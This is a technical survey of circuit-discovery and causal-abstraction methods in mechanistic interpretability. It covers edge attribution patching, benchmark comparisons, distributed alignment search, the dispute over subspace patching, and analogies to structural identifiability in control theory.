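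Here $z_u$ and $\tilde z_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and corrupted inputs, and $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to the reader's input. The estimate multiplies the change in the sender's output by the metric's sensitivity to the reader's input. One backward pass gives the gradients for all edges, and the circuit consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

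The formula assumes that the metric $m$ changes linearly with the activation $a$. If $m = a^2$ and $a$ changes from 1 to 0, the gradient at the start is 2, so the formula predicts a drop of 2 when the real drop is 1. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two values, which gives the right answer in this example. Plain EAP also fails if the metric is KL divergence from the full model, because the divergence is at its minimum of 0 before any patching, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores 0.

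EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact. Bhaskar and colleagues instead train a mask over all the edges at once. Each edge gets a number between 0 (fully corrupted) and 1 (unchanged), and training favors masks that preserve the model's output with few edges. On IOI sentences from many templates, the resulting circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's at the same faithfulness.

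### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on a common set of tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method had to provide circuits of several sizes, starting from 0.1% of the edges. For a circuit $C$ and full model $N$, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

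$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

The benchmark scores each method in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and it is higher for methods that find edges that help the model answer correctly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. For this model they report the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks an edge in the circuit above one outside it.

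| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, harder science questions in Llama-3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
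| Scoring nodes instead of edges | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with varied inputs did best on average. Exact patching did worse than its own approximations on Qwen and on the known circuit, where it ranked edges worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they used fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

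Only the AUROC column compares the selected edges with a correct answer. A CMD near 0 shows only that the method finds circuits that behave like the model. CPR is even less suitable for judging an explanation. Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, but exact patching scored 2.30 for IOI in GPT-2 small. Its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model did, probably because they left out edges that work against that name.

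Later methods have improved these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods from three teams. Averaging the scores of four methods raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with varied inputs. Another team removed edges whose effects changed sign between samples. Its CMD scores were strong overall, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its CMD was 0.45, worse than the same baseline's 0.14. A method that scored whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen. Which method was best depended on the metric.

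*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses one reason why testing edges separately fails. Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Suppressing attention to either of the first two positions shifts the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. It changes only when both are suppressed. The paper's method adjusts the gradients to approximate such joint changes. This raised the average CPR from 1.56 to 2.13, but the CMD was comparable to EAP-IG's. The method is therefore better at finding edges that promote the right answer, but there is little sign that its circuits resemble the model more closely.

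### Chains built from pairwise tests

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that even if $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects the output, $A$ may not affect the output through $B$. In a standard example from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the hiker would have died without ducking. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

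Let $A$ be 1 if the boulder falls, let $B = A$ be 1 if the hiker ducks, and let $y = 1 - A(1 - B)$ be 1 if the hiker survives.

| Intervention | $A$ | $B$ | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $A$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only the value of $A$ that $B$ reads to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Setting $A$ to 0 changes $B$ but not the output, because this removes both the danger and the response to it. The path patch in the last row reveals a connection that changing $A$ everywhere would not reveal.

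A chain can also break when $A$ has no second route to the output. Let $B = A + 2C$, and let the output be 1 if $B$ is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. When $A$ and $C$ are both 1, $B$ is 3. Changing $A$ to 0 lowers $B$ to 2, which leaves the output at 1. Patching in $B$ from a run where both inputs are 0 sets $B$ to 0 and changes the output to 0. The pairwise tests show that $A$ affects $B$ and that $B$ affects the output, but the change $A$ makes to $B$ is too small to change the output.

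Mueller cites two conditions that are together sufficient for a chain to hold: $A$ can make $B$ take any of its possible values, and every route from $A$ to the output passes through $B$. Individual heads and neurons will rarely meet these conditions, since each has many inputs and many routes bypass it.

Path patching avoids part of this problem because run 4 carries the altered value all the way to the answer. Wang and colleagues patched the path from a Duplicate Token Head to the S-Inhibition Heads and measured the resulting change in the logit difference. But they let everything after the S-Inhibition Heads recompute, so the effect could have reached the answer without passing through the Name Mover Heads. Testing the complete chain would require patching only the path that runs through all three types of head to the answer, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version allows.

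Keeping only components that affect the output can also leave out useful connections. Mueller discusses a circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small language model Pythia 70M that included a feature promoting the next number, but no edges leading into that feature. Mueller reran the search with the feature's own activation as the target, and found earlier features that detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. These local connections help explain how the model recognises the pattern, though including all such connections would soon make the graph unreadable. A claim should therefore state whether an edge affects the final answer or only the next component.

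### Edges left undetermined in a toy circuit

Even when tests identify the right components, they may not determine the edges. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 forum post, reports an experiment on a toy network with many candidate subcircuits. The tests swapped activations between a normal and a corrupted run, either throughout the subcircuit or everywhere outside it, and checked whether the network produced the normal output. Several candidates got perfect scores when the swap was inside the subcircuit. Swapping the activations outside it singled out one set of nodes, number 34. But all the versions of this set that the post compared, each with different edges, got the same score. Choosing the smallest version would not necessarily identify a single circuit, because some versions each had edges that the others lacked.

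The post suggests that activation-based methods may have reached their limit here and proposes examining the weights instead. That may be premature, because these tests swapped whole groups of activations at once. Patching one edge at a time was enough to distinguish P from S, and it might also separate some of these versions. Any versions that still agreed under every permitted patch would form an equivalence class. Choosing among them would require a new kind of experiment or a further assumption, as it can even in linear networks.

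## Causal abstraction

Patching an edge can show that one component passes a value to another, but not what the value stands for. The specified IOI claim left out the model's procedure because testing the procedure would require a prediction for each step. Causal abstraction supplies those predictions by treating the network and the proposed algorithm as two causal models of the same process. Researchers intervene on both in matching ways and check whether the results match.

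### Intervening and translating

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and someone proposes that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then outputs $S + c$. This proposal is the high-level algorithm, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one. The alignment map specifies which of the network's activations represent $S$ and how their values correspond to values of $S$.

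Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the condition that the two models have to meet:

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(N_I)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $N_I$ is the network under an intervention $I$, and $\text{Solve}$ gives the values of all the network's variables after a run. The alignment map $\tau$ translates these into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the result (left side) must give the same values as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm $A$ (right side), for every intervention that $\omega$ covers.

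For example, if a single neuron holds $S$, we can set that neuron to 9 while the input is (1, 2, 3). Translating the network's state then gives $S = 9$ and an output of 12. Setting $S$ to 9 in the algorithm gives the same values.

Geiger and colleagues call an abstraction constructive if every variable also has its own, non-overlapping group of neurons, with any remaining neurons representing no variable. These groups matter because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does not show where in the network each variable is. The map may still not be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several alignment maps between the same two models.

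### Swapping a partial sum

In practice, researchers take the values they insert from other inputs. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on one input, the source, and copy the activations that supposedly hold the variable into a run on another input, the base. Unlike in ordinary activation patching, they use the algorithm to work out in advance what the output should be.

Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 0). The source has $S = 9$, so swapping its $S$ into the algorithm's run on the base gives $9 + 3 = 12$. The base sums to 6 and the source to 9, so 12 is not the right answer to either input. A network that outputs 12 after the swap has combined the source's first two numbers with the base's third.

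An alternative algorithm first computes $T = b + c$ and then outputs $a + T$. The source has $T = 5$, so swapping $T$ gives $1 + 5 = 6$. An output of 12 is therefore evidence that the site we swapped holds $S$ rather than $T$.

But an output of 6 would be weak evidence for the rival. $T$ is 5 in both the base and the source, so the swap replaces 5 with 5, and the output would also be 6 if the network ignored this site. The source (4, 5, 1) is a better test.

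| Source, with base (1, 2, 3) | Output if the site holds $S$ | Output if the site holds $T$ | Output if the network ignores the site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 5, 0) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 1) | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Even a perfect record for $S$ does not show that the network computes $S$ as a separate step. The network might store $a$ and $b$ side by side at this site and add all three numbers only in its last layer. Swapping the whole site would still give $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. To find out, we would have to swap part of the site. If some part holds $a$ alone, swapping that part gives $4 + 2 + 3 = 9$, which the proposed algorithm cannot produce by changing $S$ to its value in the source.

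*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments in real networks for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog"). The entailment representation broke down into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not break down into representations of the things compared. The evidence that the network computes a relation is therefore stronger for equality.

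The result also concerns only the site we swapped. Another site could hold $T$, and a rival algorithm might succeed too if someone searched as hard for its variables. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that fit the same small XOR network.

### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

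$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{(x_b,\,x_s)}\Big[\,N\text{'s output after the swap} = A\text{'s output after the swap}\,\Big]$$

The probability is over pairs of a base input $x_b$ and a source input $x_s$. Researchers estimate it from a sample of pairs, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops ways to certify such estimates. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy.

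IIA is weaker than the commuting condition, which covers every variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that the score uses only the algorithm's output, not its variables, mechanisms or graph. The score is also an average, so it can hide failures. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative that takes the largest discrepancy instead.

A score also needs a baseline. In the hierarchical equality task, the network receives four objects and outputs whether the first two and the last two are alike in that both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm computes $Y_1 = (x_1 = x_2)$ and $Y_2 = (x_3 = x_4)$ and then compares $Y_1$ with $Y_2$. If half of the swaps leave $Y_1$ unchanged, the algorithm's answer doesn't change for those swaps, so a site with no effect on the output scores 50%.

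### Distributed alignment search

So far, the site has been a neuron or a group of neurons. But Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that causally important features need not align with neurons. A variable may instead correspond to a direction in activation space, to which many neurons contribute.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which two neurons encode two binary inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, so neither neuron alone holds either input. The output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The neurons are at about (0.34, 0.94) on the input (0, 1) and (0.94, −0.34) on (1, 0). Replacing the first input of the base (0, 1) with that of the source (1, 0) should change the output to 1. Swapping only the first neuron's value puts the pair at (0.94, 0.94), which is not the encoding of (1, 1), and the output stays at 0. Swapping the value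 along the rotated axis for the first input puts the pair at (1.28, 0.60), which is the encoding of (1, 1), and the output becomes 1.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such axes automatically. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + RR^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula replaces the part of $h_b$ that lies in the subspace spanned by those directions and leaves the rest alone. The search goes as follows:

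1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. For many pairs of inputs, perform the swap and let the network finish its run.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system, with a leftover subspace for activity irrelevant to the algorithm. Researchers originally chose the size $k$ by trial and error, but a later version, Boundless DAS, learns it too, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) explains.

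DAS has much more freedom than patching a head chosen in advance. It searches for the subspace that gives the proposed algorithm the best score, and researchers then use that score as evidence for the algorithm. Testing on new pairs guards against memorising the old ones, but the subspace could still reliably produce the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use.

### Causal scrubbing

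In causal scrubbing, the researcher replaces activations with others that are interchangeable under the hypothesis and predicts that the behaviour will stay the same. This differs from an interchange intervention, where the researcher makes a change and predicts the new output.

If a site holds $S$, its activations on (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 8) should be interchangeable, since $S = 3$ in both. Inserting the activation from (3, 0, 8) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should leave the output at 6. Under the false hypothesis that the site holds $T$, the activations on (1, 2, 3) and (7, 4, 1) should be interchangeable, since $T = 5$ in both. But the site holds $S$, which is 11 on (7, 4, 1), so inserting that activation changes the output to $11 + 3 = 14$ and the hypothesis fails. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input.

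The method is good at catching hypotheses that leave out something the network needs, but worse at catching those that include too much. Suppose the site holds only the sum, but someone claims that it holds $a$ and $b$ separately. Under that claim, two inputs are interchangeable only if they have the same $a$ and the same $b$. Such inputs also have the same sum, so every replacement preserves the output and the claim passes. Interchange interventions would catch this error, because swapping $a$ alone should produce 9, and swapping any part of the site would fail to produce it.

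### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching a subspace can produce exactly the predicted output for the wrong reason. The patch may activate a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs, using a direction that has no causal connection to the output.

A network with three activations, $r$, $u$ and $w$, shows this. The feature $f$ is either 1 or −1. The network copies $f$ into $r$ and $u$, keeps $w$ at 0, and outputs $y = r + 2w$. So $r$ alone determines the output, $u$ matches the feature but doesn't affect the output, and $w$ would affect the output if it changed. The base input has $f = 1$ and the source input has $f = -1$.

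| What we patch | $r$ | $u$ | $w$ | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $r$ | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| $u$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| $w$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between $u$ and $w$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Patching along $u$ or $w$ alone has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them uses the difference in $u$ to move the activations, and half of that movement is along $w$. The output flips just as it would if the feature had flipped, so the direction would count as a success under DAS. This violates Lin and Liu's assumption of pathway exclusivity.

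Makelov and colleagues had called these patches unfaithful because they use the null space, the directions that later components ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a network's real representation of a feature may also lie partly in the null space, according to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

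A small change to the toy network illustrates the reply. Let both $u$ and $w$ carry $f$, drop $r$, and let the output be $y = w$. The feature now lies along the direction halfway between $u$ and $w$, and patching that direction moves both from 1 to −1, just as changing the input does. The patch is not illusory, even though half of the direction is still in the null space.

Wu and colleagues seem right that using the null space is not enough to show that a patch is misleading, but a successful patch may still be. We can distinguish the two toy networks by patching only $w$, the part of the direction that later components read. This does nothing in the first network, where $w$ never varies, but flips the output in the second. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that a claim of faithfulness needs more evidence than the changed output, not that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability.

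*Parasite Features* extends the worry to pathways that are not dormant. If one direction separates inputs by some property and an unrelated direction steers the output, an alignment map can link them, so that a difference along the first direction moves the activations along the second. In one experiment, the researchers trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. The swaps had a strong effect in Pythia 1B, even though no competent model of English would use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

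Nobody would propose that feature, so it does little harm, but their second case is more troubling because the feature is plausible. In two-digit addition, an algorithm might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. DAS with ordinary rotations, which preserve lengths and right angles, had failed to find the carry. When the researchers also let the map stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions, it found a subspace that controlled the tens digit as predicted.

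But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces left it at 99.12% on average. The researchers acknowledge that other components may have compensated. A more telling result is that they could use the same separating direction to shift the answer by numbers other than 10, which no carry would do. The model may still represent the carry in some other form, but the experiment undermines the inference from a high IIA to the conclusion that this subspace represents the carry.

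They also prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the two classes of input, another must steer the output, and the gap between the activations and the steering threshold must be large enough relative to the spread within each class. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

### Unrestricted alignment maps

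If rotations and linear maps can go wrong, more flexible maps can go wrong completely. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that there is a perfect alignment between any network and any algorithm under five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable. This is true of text, since one could in principle list every finite string.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
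3. At every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network choose that output outright, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The alignment map may apply any reversible function to the activations of each layer. The theorem covers interventions that insert values some input or another such intervention would produce. The algorithm and the network must both solve the task, so "any algorithm" excludes algorithms that give different answers on ordinary inputs. The algorithm that computes $S$ and then $S + c$ and the one that computes $T$ and then $a + T$ are both still included, for the same network.

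The proof works by building the algorithm's computation into the alignment map. Since there are only countably many inputs, the map can assign each activation vector a code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. The coordinate that stands for $S$ therefore determines $S$. Swapping it between our base and source creates a mixed code that no ordinary input produces. The map must translate this code back into activations, and we can choose any that are not already assigned to another code. We choose activations that make the network output 12. To support the rival with the source (4, 5, 1), we would use a different map that translates the mixed code into activations that lead to 7.

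Unused activations never run out, because real-valued vectors are uncountable and the mixed codes are countable. The argument does not depend on how the network adds numbers. As Sutter and colleagues recognise, this is an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

Their experiments suggest that the problem still arises in practice. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, IIA for the natural algorithm fell substantially in the third layer when the maps were linear (in effect, rotations). That drop looks like evidence of where the network represents the two equalities, but it disappeared when the map was a reversible neural network, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% IIA even on networks with random weights.

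They also tried IOI on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on every model before training, when none could do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, since an untrained model violates its fifth condition. For the two smallest models, IIA was lower after training than before, so the score does not measure what the network learned.

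Sutter and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested an algorithm that copies the first object in the equality task and then computes the answer. IIA stayed near 50% under all the maps they tried. They suspect their non-linear maps were too small for this case, because the network's activations did seem to contain the object's identity.

### What a restricted map buys

Limiting the map to linear functions blocks the construction in the proof, because a linear map cannot assign an arbitrary destination to each mixed code. In the largest Pythia model, linear IIA rose during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, whereas IIA with an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. The linear test is therefore more informative than the unrestricted one, because it can fail and did so on models that had not learned the task.

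Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that networks represent variables linearly. If a network represents $S$ non-linearly, a linear search may miss it, and the result would wrongly count as evidence against the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they cannot formally justify doing so. Linear IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may do some of the task itself.

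How serious the dilemma is depends on how common non-linear representations are. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear representations is strong. They disagree partly because they define "non-linear" differently. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear and Geiger and colleagues count as linear but multi-dimensional. DAS can handle a circle by using a two-dimensional subspace, so this example doesn't require non-linear maps.

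Testing on new kinds of input offers some protection, whatever map is used. The non-linear IOI maps worked on new sentences that used the same names, but IIA was low when the sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. A map that captured the model's own variable for name order should have worked on new names too. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network would also help, since a claim about what the network learned should not hold equally well for an untrained copy. Neither check would necessarily expose a parasite feature, because such a feature can work on new inputs and depends on directions that training created.

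### Comparing the steps as well as the output

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that IIA never directly checks whether the network's intermediate values match the algorithm's. They borrow from program analysis and require an abstraction map, which decodes activations into the algorithm's values, and a concretisation map, which encodes those values as activations. The researcher then divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and tests four axioms.

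In the adding network, the values after the first step are $S$ and $c$, because the second step needs both. On the input (1, 2, 3), both are 3.

| Axiom | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network up to some step and decode its activations. They should match the algorithm's values at that point, here $S = 3$ and $c = 3$ |
| Component equivalence | Decode the activations before a step and apply the algorithm's version of that step. The result should match the activations decoded after the step |
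| Prefix replaceability | Run the algorithm up to some step, encode its values as activations, and let the network finish. The output should still be 6 |
| Component replaceability | Do the same for a single step, using values decoded from the network just before it |

Each equality must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on inputs from a stated distribution. We can check this by counting violations on a test set and computing a confidence interval for their rate.

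The prefix axioms are needed because small errors accumulate. If each of 10 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole chain can be wrong on up to 50%. With 20 such steps, the chain can be wrong on every input, so the accuracy of single steps guarantees nothing about the chain. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known analysis of a network for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) tested each step separately but not the accumulated steps.

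They also applied the axioms to their own small two-block transformer, which decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. According to their interpretation, the first block parses the formula into clauses and the second checks the possible assignments of true and false. This brute-force method is feasible only because five variables have just 32 assignments.

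Prefix replaceability is stricter than an interchange intervention in one respect. An interchange intervention leaves everything else at its value on the base input, so the network can still use information that the algorithm omits. Prefix replaceability removes that information by encoding only $S$ and $c$. However, the encoded activations cover the whole layer, so passing the test doesn't show which direction holds $S$.

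Palumbo and colleagues regard their four axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. For example, in the network that stores $a$ and $b$ side by side, a decoder can add the two stored numbers and report $S = 3$, and an encoder can turn $S = 3$ into any pair with that sum, such as 3 and 0. The network then passes all four tests, even though the decoder does the first addition. Both maps are linear, so restricting them to linear functions would not rule this out. Swapping only the stored $a$, which gives 9, would show that the network had not yet added the numbers.

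## Structural identifiability in control theory and in neural networks

The network that stores $a$ and $b$ side by side would pass Palumbo and colleagues' axioms no matter how many inputs someone tried. Control theory, the study of systems that respond to inputs over time, treats questions that more data cannot settle under the name structural identifiability. Bellman and Åström (1970) introduced the concept in *On Structural Identifiability* to work out how much of a system's internal structure one can infer from measurements of its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings. They focused on compartmental models, which describe how a substance moves between parts of a system, such as blood and tissue.

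### Two rates and one output

Suppose a drug leaves the blood through the kidneys at rate $k_1$ and through the liver at rate $k_2$. If $x$ is the amount in the blood, its rate of change is

$$x' = -(k_1 + k_2)\,x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x(t) = x(0)\,e^{-(k_1+k_2)t}.$$

With a dose of 10 mg and rates of (0.2, 0.3) per hour, 6.07 mg remain after one hour and 3.68 mg after two. Rates of (0.1, 0.4) give the same amounts at every moment, because the output depends only on the sum of the rates, 0.5 per hour in both cases. Better blood tests would determine the sum more precisely but not the individual rates. Measuring how fast the drug enters the urine would determine both rates, because it adds a second output, $k_1 x$.

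Let $\Phi(p)$ be the complete, noise-free output of a model with parameters $p$. The parameters are structurally identifiable if

$$\Phi(p) = \Phi(p') \;\Rightarrow\; p = p'.$$

*Input-output equivalence and identifiability* (2013) requires the map from parameters to outputs to be one-to-one. A combination of parameters $h(p)$ is identifiable if $h(p) = h(p')$ whenever $p$ and $p'$ produce the same outputs. In the drug model, $k_1 + k_2$ is identifiable but $k_1$ alone is not.

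*An easy and efficient approach for testing identifiability of parameters* (2017) attributes a slightly different definition to Bellman and Åström: the parameters are identifiable if only one setting minimises the squared difference between the measured output and the model's output, added up over time. For the drug, this total is zero along the whole line $k_1 + k_2 = 0.5$, so a fitting algorithm would return a point on that line that depends on where the search started.

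Later work distinguishes several forms of identifiability.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global | No other value fits the noise-free output | $k$ in $y = e^{-kt}$ |
| Local | No other value nearby fits, but a distant one might | $a$ and $b$ in $y = e^{-at} + e^{-bt}$, where (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.2) give the same output |
| Generic | The property holds for almost all parameter values | $k$ in $y = ae^{-kt}$, which is identifiable unless $a = 0$ |
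| Practical | Finite, noisy data determine the value precisely enough to be useful | $k$ in $y = e^{-kt}$, given enough accurate measurements |

*A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) defines "almost all" as all points outside a set of measure zero. A value drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of landing in such a set.

The global, local and generic forms are structural, because they assume perfect data. A parameter can be structurally identifiable even if realistic data cannot determine it. If the two rates in $y = e^{-at} + e^{-bt}$ are 0.300 and 0.301, noise-free data would reveal both, but any realistic measurement error would make the output look like that of a single rate. If even perfect data cannot determine a parameter, noisy data cannot either.

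The local case has a counterpart in the small network whose nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy the input. Under faithfulness tests alone, the circuits {A} and {B} are two separate answers, like the two orderings of the rates. The drug's rates are less constrained, because a continuous range of pairs fits.

### Observability, controllability and excitation

The state of a system is the set of internal values that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. A state is observable if we can work out its value from the outputs over time. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) treats each unknown parameter as a state that never changes, which makes local identifiability a special case of observability.

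Controllability is about inputs. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive its state to any value. When they can't, even a complete record of the state may leave the system undetermined. Take a system with two states, where $u$ is an input that the experimenter chooses:

$$x_1' = -x_1 + b\,x_2 + u, \qquad x_2' = -a\,x_2, \qquad x_2(0) = 0.$$

The input never reaches $x_2$, so $x_2$ stays at 0 in every experiment. We can record both states perfectly and still learn nothing about $a$ or $b$, because each only ever multiplies zero.

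Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider give the general rule for linear systems in *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026). They call the part of the state space that an experiment can reach its visible subspace. A sufficiently varied experiment uniquely determines how the system behaves within this subspace but does not constrain its behaviour elsewhere. If the system has $n$ states and the visible subspace has $k$ dimensions, then $n(n-k)$ numbers remain free. In the example, $n = 2$ and $k = 1$, so the two free numbers are $a$ and $b$.

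The input must be "sufficiently varied" because a constant input can leave different parameter values indistinguishable. Suppose $x' = -cx + du$, and $u$ is held at 1 after $x$ has settled at 1. Since $x$ no longer changes, the data determine only that $c = d$, so (1, 1) and (2, 2) both fit. If the input varies, the two can be told apart because the second system responds twice as fast. Control theorists call an input persistently exciting if it varies enough to prevent this ambiguity. Ulusarslan and colleagues prove that one experiment with a persistently exciting input of high enough order gives as much information as trying every possible input from the same starting state.

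Prompts are a weak form of excitation for a language model. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so we cannot tell from recordings on these sentences alone what a head would do without the repetition. Patching is much stronger because it can set a component's output directly, which is like changing $x_2$ itself.

### Why internal coordinates stay undetermined

Even a linear system that is fully controllable and observable is determined only up to a change of internal coordinates if its parameters are otherwise unrestricted. These two systems have the same output for every input, provided both start at zero:

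$$x' = -x + u,\quad y = 2x \qquad\qquad z' = -z + 2u,\quad y = z$$

Substituting $z = 2x$ into the first gives the second, so we cannot tell from the output whether the hidden value is $x$ or $2x$. In general, a linear system has the form $x' = Ax + Bu$, $y = Cx$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices. Replacing the state $x$ with $Tx$, for any invertible matrix $T$, changes the matrices to $TAT^{-1}$, $TB$ and $CT^{-1}$ but does not change the relation between input and output.

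Extra knowledge can rule out equivalent systems. If we already know that the output is twice the hidden value, only the first system fits. *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981) turns this into a test. A completely controllable and observable system is identifiable if and only if no other candidate system is equivalent to it in this algebraic sense.

The eigenvalues of $A$ stay the same under any change of coordinates. An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Av = \lambda v$, so $A$ only scales $v$. Both systems above have the eigenvalue −1, which sets how quickly the response to an input fades.

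Attention heads have the same freedom, since doubling every query vector and halving every key vector leaves a head's attention scores unchanged. More general transformations of the queries also cancel out if the matching inverse is applied to the keys. A claim about what the third entry of a query vector represents therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates that does not affect claims about the scores.

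### Measuring part of a network

In *Identifiability of dynamical networks with partial node measurements* (2018), Hendrickx, Gevers and Bazanella study a problem that looks much more like circuit analysis. The experimenter knows which directed connections could exist between a network's nodes and can add a known signal to every node, which they call exciting it, but can measure only some of the nodes. They ask which connection strengths the measurements determine.

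In their model, each connection has a transfer function that describes how the receiver responds over time. For an example, constant gains are enough. The gain $G_{ij}$ is the amount by which node $i$ changes when node $j$ changes by 1. If $w$ lists the node values and $r$ the added signals, then

$$w = Gw + r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = (I - G)^{-1}r.$$

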